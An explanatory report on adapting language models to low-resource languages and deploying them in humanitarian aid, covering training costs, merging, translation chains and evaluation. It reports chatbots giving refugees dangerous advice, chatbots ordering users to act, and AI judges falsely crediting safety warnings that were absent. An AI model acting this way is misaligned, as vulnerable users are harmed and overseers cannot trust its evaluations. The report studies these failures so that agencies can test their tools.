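- Chichewa web text
- educational English web pages
- more of those English pages, machine-translated into Chichewa

It came to about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Half of the text in each language was machine-translated. GPT-5 had rewritten the other half to tidy and expand it, so the models saw almost no Chichewa exactly as a person had written it. The fine-tuning set had about 720,000 examples, roughly half in English. Only 688 were originally written in Chichewa, and nearly all the other Chichewa examples were machine-translated.

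Each score below is an average over 12 tests in Chichewa or Māori, or 15 tests in English. The English column lists the Chichewa model's score first, then the Māori model's.

| Chat model | Chichewa | Māori | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 36.9 | 37.0 | 60.4 |
| Adapted, 4 billion | 50.9 | 48.4 | 65.3 / 64.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 44.5 | 42.8 | 67.9 |
| Adapted, 12 billion | 55.5 | 52.3 | 74.0 / 73.6 |
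| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 49.9 | 45.5 | not given |

The small adapted models did slightly better than a Gemma model nearly seven times their size. Their average English performance did not fall, but the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model got worse at writing short computer programs (from 68.9 to 55.5) and solving hard reasoning puzzles (from 50.4 to 44.2). The 12-billion-parameter model lost only 1.4 points on programming.

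Microsoft's Azure Translator translated both the training text and most of the tests, so the models may have learned its style of Chichewa as well as the language. The evidence for this is mixed. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model gained about 12 points on the nine machine-translated tests and only 4.5 and 7.2 points on the two multiple-choice tests translated by professionals. But in the finished chat models, the largest gain, 26 points, was on one of the professionally translated tests.

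### Most of the gain came from raw text

The developers also trained the 4-billion Chichewa model on four versions of the corpus. Before any training, Gemma scored 39.95 in Chichewa.

| Pretraining text | Chichewa score |
|---|---|
| Raw Chichewa web text | 48.77 |
| The same text, rewritten by GPT-5 | 49.44 |
| Rewritten Chichewa plus English | 49.60 |
| Rewritten Chichewa, English and translated Chichewa | 51.82 |

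About three-quarters of the total gain came from the raw text alone, which helps small groups because the other steps cost far more than the training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Four passes over 433 million tokens with 4 billion weights therefore take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 39 hours on a graphics processor that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Fine-tuning adds about 20 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, the whole run costs under $200. Training on the raw Chichewa alone would cost around $40.

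Translating the English pages and instructions is much more expensive. They contain about 1.2 billion characters, so a commercial service charging $10 per million characters would cost about $12,000, not including GPT-5's rewriting. Free translation models would avoid that bill, but they scored 43 and 47 on the round-trip test, compared with 68 for Azure.

LoRA didn't save much here. It achieved 31% of the gain from training all the weights with matrices of size 64, and 81% with size 512. Learning a language seems to require larger changes to a model than learning to read one script, since size 32 was enough for Sinhala OCR.

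### Merging two models

The adapted model had become worse in many other languages, so the developers merged it with Google's own chat version of Gemma. Both models started from the same pretrained weights, so each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other. The formula they used for the final models amounts to a weighted average:

$$M = (1-\lambda)\,G + \lambda E$$

Here *G* is Google's chat model, *E* is the adapted model and λ is the share of *E* in the merged model. If a weight is 0.50 in *G* and 0.30 in *E*, then with λ = 0.6 it is 0.38 in the merged model. The developers chose 0.6 because it gave the best average over Chichewa and English, although 0.7 was best for Chichewa alone.

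Merging takes no further training, and it restored most of the performance the model had lost in other languages, as well as its safety behaviour. On ToxiGen, an English test of toxic content, Gemma scored 81.5, the adapted 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged model 77.6. All the safety tests were in English, so they don't show whether the merged model refuses dangerous requests in Chichewa. *BYOL* acknowledges that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

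Merging fails if the two models don't share a starting point. It is also harder if only one model's vocabulary has been extended, because the new tokens have no counterpart in the other model to average with.

### Dividing training among languages

A model for several languages also needs a rule for how often each one appears in training. If the text is used as it comes, the largest language takes nearly everything. A common correction is to sample each language in proportion to its size raised to a power *t*:

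$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j n_j^{\,t}}$$

Here *n* is a language's number of tokens and *p* is its share of training. Setting *t* to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 gives every language the same share. Another method, UniMax, divides training as evenly as possible but limits how many times any text is repeated. *AfriqueLlama 8B* and *Lugha-Llama* use it.

Suppose three languages have 10 billion, 1 billion and 10 million tokens, and training runs for 11.01 billion tokens, the total of all three. The table shows each language's share of the training tokens and, in brackets, how many times the model goes through that language's text.

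| Rule | 10 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 90.8% (1) | 9.1% (1) | 0.09% (1) |
| *t* = 0.5 | 74.2% (0.8) | 23.5% (2.6) | 2.3% (26) |
| *t* = 0 | 33.3% (0.4) | 33.3% (3.7) | 33.3% (367) |
| UniMax, at most 5 passes | 54.1% (0.6) | 45.4% (5) | 0.45% (5) |

At *t* = 0.5 the smallest language gets 26 times as much training as at *t* = 1, but only by repeating the same text. After many repetitions, a model starts to memorise passages instead of learning how the language works, which is almost certain to happen at *t* = 0. No sampling rule adds new words or subjects, so balancing helps most where a language has a moderate amount of text that a larger language would otherwise outweigh.

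Data Science for Social Impact faces this problem with its AfirkaLLM corpus, in which Swahili has about 3.5 billion tokens. Without balancing, a language with a million tokens would appear 3,500 times less often than Swahili. With *t* = 0.5, it would appear 59 times less often. Part 1 of the lab's series, from October 2026, announces a "temper" setting to flatten the imbalance but leaves the training results, computing costs and remaining gaps to parts 2 to 4. It does not yet show how much balancing helps the smaller languages or harms the larger ones.

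### Training a small model from scratch

Some African developers train a model from scratch, which lets them design the vocabulary for their own languages. They collect text, build a tokeniser from it, pretrain a small model and then fine-tune it. *InkubaLM* (Shikwambane, 2024) describes an early model of this kind from the South African company Lelapa AI. The model has 400 million weights and was trained on 2.4 billion tokens, 1.9 billion of them in Zulu, Yorùbá, Hausa, Swahili and Xhosa.

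MORENA, from the South African startup Vambo AI, is newer and larger, with 1.5 billion weights. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), it covers 12 African languages, English and French, and anyone can download it. Isheanesu Misi, a co-founder, says it beats a Google model eight times its size at "African text modeling". *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (Udinmwen, 2026) repeats this claim and adds that MORENA also beats models from Meta and Alibaba. "Text modelling" normally means predicting the next word, so doing it well is only weak evidence that MORENA can answer a question correctly. Vambo recommends fine-tuning the model before use.

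Misi also calls MORENA the largest open African model trained from scratch. But Hugging Face's *Aura-2B* page lists a 1.8-billion-weight model trained from scratch on a balanced mix of 37 African languages and four others. Misi's claim can only be true if Aura came out later or Misi doesn't count it as African. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages* that the University of Cape Town's computer science department introduced its own model, MzansiLM, in June 2026. The department describes it as a first among publicly available models.

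The main obstacle is a shortage of text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens of text for each weight. A model of MORENA's size would therefore need 30 billion tokens, far more than the 18.6 billion in the whole AfirkaLLM corpus. The *BYOL* corpus has roughly 290 million tokens of Chichewa, half of them machine-translated, which would be enough for only about 14 million weights. This is why these models pool many languages and add English or French.

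Computing is a smaller obstacle. By the same estimate as before, training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens takes about 250 hours on one graphics processor and costs about $750. This supports Misi's point that such models don't need billion-dollar budgets, although the estimate leaves out staff, data and failed attempts.

Small models are also useful offline. At four bits per weight, a model with 1.5 billion weights takes up 0.75 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. *Tether Releases Open Offline Translation Models for 19 African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes free translation models from the cryptocurrency company Tether that run entirely on phones and laptops. These could help a field worker without a signal, and messages never leave the device. A model that only translates can be far smaller than a chatbot that also has to store medical or legal knowledge.

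### Translating the question and the answer

For the least-resourced languages, the last route leaves the chat model unchanged. One program translates the user's question into English, a strong model answers it, and another program translates the answer back. The agency can switch to a better chat model at any time without retraining anything. However, both translations can introduce errors. If each one keeps the meaning of 85% of messages, and the errors are independent, only about 72% of messages keep their meaning through both.

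*BYOL* tested this for Inuktitut. Web text in Inuktitut is too scarce for continued pretraining, but the legislature of Nunavut, in northern Canada, publishes its debates in Inuktitut and English. The debates gave the team 1.3 million sentence pairs, and news articles and children's books added about 30,000. The team also made synthetic pairs by back-translation, which matches real sentences with translations from a rough first model.

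The resulting models scored 51.2 on chrF++ into English and 45.7 into Inuktitut. Azure scored 48.5 and 43.5, and GPT-5 scored 35.7 and 29.2 with five examples in the prompt. The team then gave three OpenAI models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by more than 50% when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English first raised accuracy by 14.6 points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for GPT-5, but much of the gap remained.

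The test did not cover translation back into Inuktitut, which the translators did less well, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter. Few languages have as much parallel text as Inuktitut. An agency planning the same approach for Kanuri would have to find or build a translator first.

### Sentence pairs from old grammar books

Libraries may hold the material for such a translator. Meng and colleagues tried to extract it from scanned books on 20 languages. An OCR model transcribed each page, and a vision-language model used the page image and the text to pick out sentences printed with their translations. It needed the image because the layout, such as two parallel columns, often shows which sentences belong together. On a hand-checked sample from a manual of Mambae, a language of Timor-Leste, their method found 77% of the sentence pairs and made no false matches. The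 best standard method that also worked without a dictionary found 46% of the pairs, and only 28% of its matches were correct.

Software then removed word lists, fragments and pairs of very unequal length. The team also had to modernise the spelling for many of the languages, and for several it dropped the accents. The result averaged 2,578 pairs per language, with a median of about 1,330. Iloko, from the Philippines, and Kimbundu, from Angola, accounted for more than half of the total.

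For each sentence to translate, the team put the 512 most similar pairs into a prompt for Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights. The table shows average chrF++ scores, with NLLB for comparison.

| Task | Qwen, no examples | Qwen, 512 examples | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into 11 languages NLLB lacks | 9.4 | 30.8 | none |
| Into 9 languages NLLB covers | 20.8 | 29.7 | 36.7 |
| Out of the 11 | 23.7 | 34.7 | 15.2 |
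| Out of the 9 | 40.8 | 42.8 | 46.1 |

Across all 20 languages, the examples added 15.8 points for translation into the low-resource language and 6.9 for translation out of it. Only Dogri, an Indian language, did not improve in both directions, possibly because an AI coding tool had worked out its spelling rules. In 27 Creole languages, without any spelling rules, the score for translating into them rose from 16.9 to 35.7.

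These are large gains from a very low start, but a score of about 30 probably still means poor translations. No speakers judged the output, but GPT-4.1's Kanuri translations scored around 24 on a similar measure, and judges rarely preferred them to human ones. NLLB was still better on average for the languages it covers. Book sentences were also less effective as examples than professionally translated sentences or others close to the test material. With those better examples, the average score for translation into the low-resource languages was 38.8, compared with 30.4 with book sentences.

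### Which route suits a small budget

A group with little money should first test existing translators and models on about a hundred of its own sentences and have a speaker of the language judge the results. The models in these studies date from 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may already handle the language. If none is good enough, the best way to add the language depends on what the group already has.

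| Route | Main expense | Suits a small group when |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences in the prompt | Scanning books, and longer prompts | The language has almost no web text and staff can check every translation |
| Fine-tuning | Writing good examples | An open model already reads the language |
| Continued pretraining | Cleaning the text, and an engineer's time | At least several million words exist, and the group can skip synthetic text at first |
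| Merging | Very little | It already has an adapted model and must keep other languages working |
| Training from scratch | Collecting billions of tokens | Rarely; fine-tuning an existing small model such as MORENA is cheaper |
| Translation both ways | Sentence pairs, or fees for a translation service | A translator has passed a test in both directions |

Translating a sentence with 512 example pairs of about 40 tokens each takes a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, that costs 4 cents a sentence, which is affordable for a leaflet but not for a hotline with 100,000 messages a month.

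## What aid organisations meet when they deploy these tools

Aid organisations use language tools mainly for four jobs: answering people's questions, taking in complaints, copying paper records into databases and translating reports for one another. Poor support for a language causes different problems in each. Most of these jobs use several tools in sequence, so each tool works from any mistakes the previous one made.

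### Informing people

A chatbot responds to questions with answers that staff have approved or a language model has written. It can misinterpret a question or reply badly, and it is no use to people who can't read, have no internet connection or don't speak any of its languages.

CLEAR Global ran into this last problem in northeast Nigeria, where it worked with aid agencies from 2017 until it closed its offices in June 2025. Maria Jargon's evaluation of that programme, *From Words to Impact* (2025), describes Shehu, a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccination in English, Hausa and Kanuri. People could type questions in their own words on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. Over 6,000 people had more than 86,000 conversations with Shehu, and 93.3% of users rated it trustworthy. Women in particular felt more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking men.

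But Shehu's users were mostly literate people with good connections, such as civil servants, students and health workers, so many who used it in Kanuri could probably have read the same advice in Hausa or English. The $70,000 budget limited the chatbot to 20 common questions. There is no direct evidence that it raised vaccination rates. Community members suggested a short code that anyone could dial for a list of questions and answers, even on a phone without internet. CLEAR Global's other chatbot, Hajiya, reached people through community leaders, which made it harder for everyone else to use.

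Recorded voice messages avoid most of these obstacles. Kemp (2024), in *Language and Digital Humanitarian Action*, describes Mobile Vaani, a phone service that has reached over a million people in 12 languages across some 20 Indian states. A caller rings and hangs up, and the system calls back at no charge. It plays recordings in a loop, and the caller presses 1, 3 or 5 to skip one, like it or record a reply. The service needs no speech recognition or machine translation, so it works in any language that someone is willing to record. Adding a language takes human work, however. One provider estimated that translating, adapting and voicing all its content in one more language would cost about $10,000.

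Language models can write far more answers than a team can record, but people still have to check them. The International Rescue Committee, a large aid organisation, tested them at Signpost, its information service, which runs in nearly 30 countries and 25 languages. In early pilots, the answers met Signpost's standards about 75% of the time. Staff productivity rose by nearly 70%, even though staff had to review answers before it was safe to send them. The organisation doesn't break down the 75% by language, so the rate may be much lower in Pashto than in English.

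Some chatbot answers were factually correct but still bad. Signpost added a fourth measure of quality, "Managing Expectations", to its original three because its protection officers, who deal with violence and abuse, saw chatbots ordering users to take action. A frightened person may obey an order even if she would have questioned the same advice worded as a suggestion.

The organisation has since built its own system for making chatbots and piloted it in eight countries, and in some places the system answers people directly. Its assistant for newcomers to the United States works in Dari/Farsi, English, Spanish and Swahili. In northeast Nigeria, aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers, grew from about 400 users to 4,700. These figures measure use, and the organisation says it does not yet know whether its current programmes will have the impact it hopes for.

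### Hearing complaints and feedback

A complaints line receives calls, voice messages and texts. A manager needs a short record of each in English or French, filed by topic and urgency. Software can transcribe, translate and sort the messages, but each step can fail.

Talk to Loop, a feedback platform that Kemp describes, worked in 15 languages in six countries. Automatic transcription was generally poor in all of them except English, so moderators corrected the transcripts or typed out the messages themselves. Loop estimated that the software still saved about 25% of moderators' time. The platform suspended its service in February 2024 for lack of money.

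Transcription is improving for some languages. UNICEF's *AI in Play* (2026) reports on work with three African startups that collected data, fine-tuned models and tested them in schools and clinics. By April 2026, the word error rate for Bambara had fallen from 42% to 22%, and the character error rate from 15% to 8%. Dividing the character error rate by the word error rate gives a rough estimate of the share of letters that are wrong in each incorrect word. This stayed at about 36%, so the software got fewer words wrong, but the errors in them were about as severe as before. At a 22% word error rate, most sentences would still contain a mistake. UNICEF doesn't specify how much of the test speech came from children, who are usually harder to transcribe than adults.

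Even fairly good tools lose many messages when they work in a chain. Suppose 80% of messages survive transcription, 80% of those survive translation, and the software sorts 90% of the remainder correctly. The share that arrives intact is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.576$$

or about 58%. To get nine messages in ten through, each of the three steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time. The multiplication assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If the same faint recordings defeat all three tools, up to 80% of messages could get through, and if the failures never overlap, only 50% will.

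Some messages with translation errors are still useful. A complaint about a broken pump can reach the water team with several words wrong, but an accusation against a staff member is useless, or dangerous, if the translation confuses who did what to whom.

The losses also fall unevenly. The following rates are invented, but the differences between languages in earlier tests make them plausible.

| | Messages sent | After transcription | After translation | After sorting |
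|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (95%, 95%, 95%) | 1,000 | 950 | 903 | 857 |
| Kanuri (60%, 50%, 90%) | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 270 |

The two groups complain equally often, but the manager sees three times as many complaints from Hausa speakers and may send them more help as a result. Maria Haas, a data-protection researcher at Maastricht University, warns of a similar effect when AI systems learn from data that leaves people out. It threatens the principle of impartiality, under which aid should depend on need alone. Such a pattern would be hard to detect in northeast Nigeria because, according to Jargon, the shared system that combines complaints from several organisations does not record which language people used or whether a complaint failed because of the language.

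The 90% figure for sorting may be too high. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether social media posts and news reports mentioned human rights violations. They varied the language of the instructions, which included Lingala and Burmese, but the posts and reports were all in Russian, Ukrainian or English. The test therefore doesn't show how well models sort complaints written in Lingala or Burmese.

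Four of the models gave similar results whatever the language of the instructions. The two smallest, with 7 and 8 billion weights, were erratic, and with Lingala or Burmese instructions they wrongly flagged more than 80% of harmless texts. Nemkova and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers trained the models to follow instructions rather than to size, but the experiment can't separate these causes because the erratic models were also the smallest. An agency that must use a small model should at least try giving it instructions in English.

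Even three of the steadier models missed 28% to 35% of the violations. If sorting catches only 70% of serious complaints, the chain above delivers 45% of them.

Some people cannot use these services at all. Kemp reports that Twa refugee women from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) could not use a mobile service in Uganda for reporting sexual exploitation. Only three young men in their community of 200 shared a language with the organisations running it. Good language support also does not guarantee that organisations will act on complaints. In a camp at Bama in northeast Nigeria, people told Jargon that they knew how to complain, but that problems such as the lack of medical help at night had gone unaddressed for years.

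### Digitising paper forms and records

Here a model turns photographs of registration forms, clinic registers or complaint slips into database rows. Aid organisations have published few results for this job, but the OCR tests suggest that the first errors will be in names and addresses in the local script, probably in part because the rest of a form rarely helps a model guess a name.

If software reads each letter correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will get a full 20-letter name right 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per letter, that falls to 36%. A family whose name differs between the ration list and its identity card may have trouble collecting food. It is safer to let software read the numbers and tick boxes, and have a clerk type each name and read it back to the person.

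Longer documents are also hard for software to translate. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) quotes a co-founder of the Refugee Translation Project in New York as saying that handwritten statements often contain metaphors and idioms that make no sense when translated literally. Another translator found that machines could not handle some Dari words for relatives, or military ranks that matter to former soldiers' claims. If software turns a photograph of a document directly into English without keeping a transcript in the original language, a reviewer can't easily tell whether it misread the handwriting or mistranslated the words.

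Aid organisations can also use forms to record which language a person speaks. In 2017, the UN's migration agency drew on CLEAR Global's research to add language questions to its tracking of displaced people in Nigeria, and a large needs survey followed in 2019. Jargon found that agencies now collect this information more systematically but don't always analyse or share it.

### Translating reports for coordination

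Aid agencies coordinate mostly in English or French, while many local organisations write in other languages. ReliefWeb, the information site of the UN's humanitarian coordination office, publishes over 50,000 reports a year. Its *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* describes how it tried to address this language difference with the AI company Dataminr. They built software that translated reports from Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian into English, and began work on extracting key figures, such as the number of people affected.

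Both parts worked as demonstrations, but neither went into regular use. ReliefWeb blames staff changes and a wider reorganisation, which stopped the work before testing was complete. It gives no accuracy figures. Portuguese, Arabic and Ukrainian have far more data than Hausa or Somali, so good results in them would be weak evidence of how well such tools work in the languages spoken in many crises.

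ReliefWeb had not resolved questions about how to check extracted figures and keep them consistent. For example, if a report says that a flood displaced 2,000 families and the translation says 2,000 people, a reader will underestimate the need by a factor of about five. A quick check won't catch the mistake, because the sentence will be fluent and the number will match the original. Other organisations may then copy the figure into their own plans.

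Translating reports doesn't help people who can't contribute to them. In eastern DRC, a UN agency coordinates with partners and communities through a WhatsApp group in French and Swahili. Kemp points out that only community representatives who have a smartphone and can read one of those languages can take part, which excludes most women and speakers of dozens of local languages.

### Who is left out when only one language is supported

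In 2017, aid organisations in northeast Nigeria communicated mostly in Hausa, the first language of 31% of people in the conflict area. By 2019, CLEAR Global also supported Kanuri, Fulani, Shuwa Arabic, Mandara, Marghi, Kibaku, Waha and Bura-Pabir. This raised the share of people agencies could potentially reach in their first language to 83%.

The increase from 31% to 83% overstates the gain in understanding, because many people speak Hausa as a second language. Kemp cites a survey in which about 17% of people in northeast Nigeria, disproportionately women, did not speak Hausa well or at all. Hausa alone could therefore reach most people in some form. The other languages matter most for that 17%, and for conversations about violence or illness.

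Nobody knows how many people the extra languages reached. Jargon found inconsistent records and few measurements of results. Only 26 of 534 people answered the evaluation's survey, and those who agreed to interviews tended to know CLEAR Global well or to have had good experiences with it. In a separate study of 344 people in eight communities in early 2025, most said they received information in a language they understood well, and many had noticed an improvement.

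At the camp visited in Bama, by contrast, most posters were in English, and even those with some Kanuri often gave the most important messages only in English. Staff spoke mainly Kanuri, which suited most residents, but at least two women in one discussion group did not speak it and relied on others to interpret.

The same thing happens elsewhere on a larger scale. During the 2022 floods in Pakistan, the authorities sent text-message warnings in Urdu and English, and speakers of Saraiki, Balochi and Sindhi missed vital warnings. In Somalia, tests showed that Maay speakers may not understand polio messages in the dominant dialect. When a UN agency planned to bring a Nigerian app for reporting gender-based violence to the DRC, it and its partners wanted to start with French, the main home language of fewer than 2.5% of the population.

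An agency may not notice the people it has missed, because its usage figures cover only those who use the service. Kemp found that providers choose large languages partly because donors reward them for the number of people reached. This can be reasonable on a fixed budget, but it favours people who already have other sources of information.

### Documented harm and feared harm

The clearest documented harm comes from asylum cases. Rest of World describes an Afghan refugee who told US officials in interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone. A translation tool changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, and the court rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. A translator found the mistake when reviewing the documents. Rest of World gives the language as Pashto, while a PBS interview about what appears to be the same case gives it as Dari. These reports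 do not show how often such errors happen.

Estimates of how often machine translation causes problems in asylum cases are weak. Rest of World quotes a translator who expected machine translation to make at least 40% of decisions on Afghan asylum applications wrong. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) reports a translator's estimate that 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had problems with machine translation. The first figure is a prediction about decisions, and the second is an impression of past cases. Both translators worked with Respond Crisis Translation, a network that helps asylum seekers, so the two figures may have the same origin.

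Testing can reveal dangerous answers before they hurt anyone. In Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, linguists assessed how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered refugees' questions in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. One question came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, which can be signs of tuberculosis. The person could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. In every non-English test, the models listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused and urged the person to get medical care, but it never did so in Arabic, Pashto or Kurdish.

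Other answers were unsafe because of the user's situation. A reply in Farsi advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. When asked how to enrol an undocumented child in school, a model suggested contacting the local authorities, which could lead to detention. Both replies would be just as dangerous if translated perfectly. Respond Crisis Translation campaigns for more funding for human translators, so it has an interest in the result, but the data is public, so others can check it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

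Eligibility messages can fail without any AI. Fortune (2023) reports that after a storm in September 2022, Alaska Native residents opened papers from FEMA, the US disaster agency, expecting instructions in Yup'ik or Iñupiaq, and found bizarre phrases instead. One read "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny", according to the Peninsula Clarion, and another document was entirely in Inuktitut, a language spoken in Canada. FEMA fired the contractor and said that nobody lost aid because of the errors. KYUK (2025), a local broadcaster, says that the mistranslations prompted a civil rights investigation and changes in FEMA's policy. There is no evidence that the contractor used AI.

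When another storm struck the region in October 2025, High Country News reported worries that AI would now produce the translations. It is reasonable to take these worries seriously after what happened in 2022, but they concern a feared harm, so they shouldn't be counted with the rejected asylum claim.

### English tools can still help staff

A tool that works only in English can be worth having if its users know English and can judge the answers. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone. They analysed 40,350 questions from 469 teachers over 17 months and, for a sample of them, compared the chatbot's answers with Google search results.

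The biggest difference was in data use. A search result took an average of 2,499 kilobytes to load, and a chatbot answer took 0.8. At local mobile prices, loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41, while a thousand chatbot answers cost $0.30 in 2024, including the cost of running the model. The chatbot's operator paid for the model, which made up nearly all of the $0.30, so the data for a thousand answers would have cost the teachers less than a tenth of a cent.

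The researchers also asked 25 teachers from around the world to rate answers to 100 of the questions, without telling them where each answer came from. The raters found inaccuracies in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the search results. This comparison is somewhat unfair to web search, because people normally look at several results and each rater saw only one. But the chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, and a current model should do better.

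Teachers kept using it, though less over time. About 70% were active in their first month and roughly 25% in the seventeenth. The median teacher asked about three questions a month. Björkegren and colleagues stress that these teachers speak English and are used to judging information. In the surveyed group, 95% said English was a main language at home. The results therefore don't apply to a farmer who speaks only Mende, a major language of Sierra Leone.

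Agencies could use such tools to indirectly help people whose languages the tools don't support. A nurse who speaks Kanuri and English could look up a treatment in English, check it against what she knows, and explain it in Kanuri. Some of the providers Kemp interviewed make a broader version of this argument. One says digital tools can handle the 60–70% of people who don't need a face-to-face meeting, which leaves staff free to meet the rest. This works only if the agency uses the saved time for the people the tool can't serve, so it should budget for those visits before launch.

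Haas adds that a flawed tool should be compared with what people would otherwise have. In a clinic with no specialist, an imperfect medical model may be an improvement. But a Kanuri chatbot that gives wrong advice is harder to defend where a radio programme could give the right advice in the same language.

### Testing a tool before using it

An agency can start with published evidence. CLEAR Global mapped language technology in 23 countries of West and Central Africa for UNICEF. It profiled 34 of the region's more than 1,600 languages (about 2%), assessed 32 organisations that build tools or data, and gathered test results from 19 peer-reviewed sources. For some of the profiled languages, including Koyraboro Senni and Maasina Fulfulde, it found no feasible way to evaluate tools with publicly available resources. Where priority languages had no published scores, it had people test tools by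 hand. UNICEF's data specialist for the region wants country offices to ask which tool suits the purpose and what evidence there is, rather than whether they can use language AI.

An agency's own calls and messages make the best test set for an AI tool, but people in danger may not feel free to refuse consent. Čechovič et al. (2025), in *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, avoided this problem by staging refugee-support meetings. Two officers from an integration centre ran the meetings, so they closely resembled real ones. An agency could stage calls between its hotline staff and volunteers who speak the language, using the same cheap phones as its callers.

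Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the public dataset behind the test of refugees' questions, offers a model for evaluating chatbots. It has 120 prompts written by experts. Native speakers rated whether the answers were practical, accurate, safe, respectful and fair, and whether the chatbot wrongly refused to answer. The licence forbids commercial use and any use meant to replace human interpreters in critical work.

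The size of the test set limits what it can prove. If a tool makes a dangerous mistake in a share *p* of messages, the chance of seeing none in *n* test messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a medical chatbot answers 100 test messages without a dangerous mistake, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be about 3%. On a hotline with 10,000 messages a month, that would be 300 dangerous replies. If it makes none in 300 test messages, the rate could still be about 1%, or 100 dangerous replies a month. Testing alone therefore can't make a medical chatbot safe enough to run without supervision.

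The refugee test supports Marivate's objection to letting one model judge another. Linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy between languages in 241 cases, while an AI judge flagged them in 159. The AI judge expressed no uncertainty in any of its 655 evaluations, and several times it credited an answer with a safety warning that wasn't there.

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by Mozilla.ai, tested three programs that check a chatbot's answers against a written policy. It used 30 asylum scenarios, each in English and Farsi, and a person checked the translations. When the researchers switched the policy from English to Farsi without changing its meaning, one checker, Glider, changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers, depending on the chatbot. Another, FlowJudge, hardly changed its scores, but it was more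 lenient than the human reviewer. Both checkers sometimes criticised statements that the answers didn't contain. Only one person provided the human scores, so small differences between those scores and the checkers' mean little.

Reviewers need to know the users' circumstances as well as the language. A fluent Farsi speaker with no experience of asylum might approve the advice to call the embassy. Two reviewers per answer are better than one, because their disagreements show where the instructions are unclear or the dialect varies.

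**Error thresholds should depend on the risk.** A mistake that sends a refugee to the police does more harm than one that sends a complaint to the wrong office, so a single pass mark makes little sense. The thresholds below are suggestions for discussion, not published standards, and a tool should meet them in each language separately.

| Use | Likely bad outcome | Possible threshold | Human check |
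|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting general feedback | Complaint reaches the wrong team | 80% sorted correctly | Staff reread one in ten |
| Opening hours and distribution dates | Wasted journey | 95% correct, from approved text only | Staff answer follow-up questions |
| Eligibility and names on lists | Family loses its rations | No refusal by software alone | Staff confirm every change |
| Medical and protection advice | Injury, detention or death | No dangerous mistake in at least 300 tests | A speaker approves every reply |

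Signpost's early pilots reached about 75%, so by these thresholds they were right to keep staff between the model and the public. Signpost's 2025 roadmap included a risk assessment to help decide whether AI should answer people directly.

When the tool can't help, users need a way to reach a person who speaks their language. Passing a Kanuri caller to an operator who speaks only Hausa doesn't solve the problem. Kemp describes services that route questions to staff in another country when nobody locally speaks the language. This works as long as those staff know enough about local services.

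The agency should also work out how many staff it needs to handle the messages the tool passes on. If a hotline gets 10,000 messages a month, passes 30% of them to staff, and each takes four minutes, that is 200 hours of work a month, more than one full-time job. The tool will pass on a larger share of messages in languages it handles less well, so speakers of those languages will wait longest unless the agency hires more staff who speak them.

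## Who pays for, owns and maintains local-language tools

A tool that passes its tests still needs someone to run it. Servers cost money every month, clinics change their opening hours, and an update to a messaging app can break a chatbot. Staff have to answer the messages the tool passes on. Pilot grants mostly pay for building a tool and showing that it works, so these later costs often have no budget.

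### Why projects end after the pilot

Many of CLEAR Global's own language technology projects ended after the pilot, according to its summary of an independent evaluation it commissioned in June 2025. The usual reasons were funding priorities and a lack of ways to hand the work over to local partners. Developing apps, training models and hosting servers had also spread its staff too thin. The evaluators praised its datasets and its network of more than 100,000 linguists.

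CLEAR Global has decided to concentrate on datasets and to open its recording platform, TWB Voice, to other organisations. This suits its strengths, but somebody else must then host and maintain the tools, and handing them over was already the weak point.

Mandefro (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, found similar problems in 11 case studies from NetHope, a technology association of aid organisations. The cases range from flood forecasts to chatbots, and the organisations reported their own results. The clearest example is DEEP, a platform for analysing reports about crises, which closed in 2024. Mandefro blames the end of its funding, but also notes that its main partners had moved to other tools. Closing a platform can be reasonable when its users have a replacement, which weakens DEEP as evidence of a funding failure. Staffing was the problem for the International Committee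 of the Red Cross, which had to hire contractors because it could not keep the machine-learning skills for its population-mapping tool in-house.

### Free software still costs money

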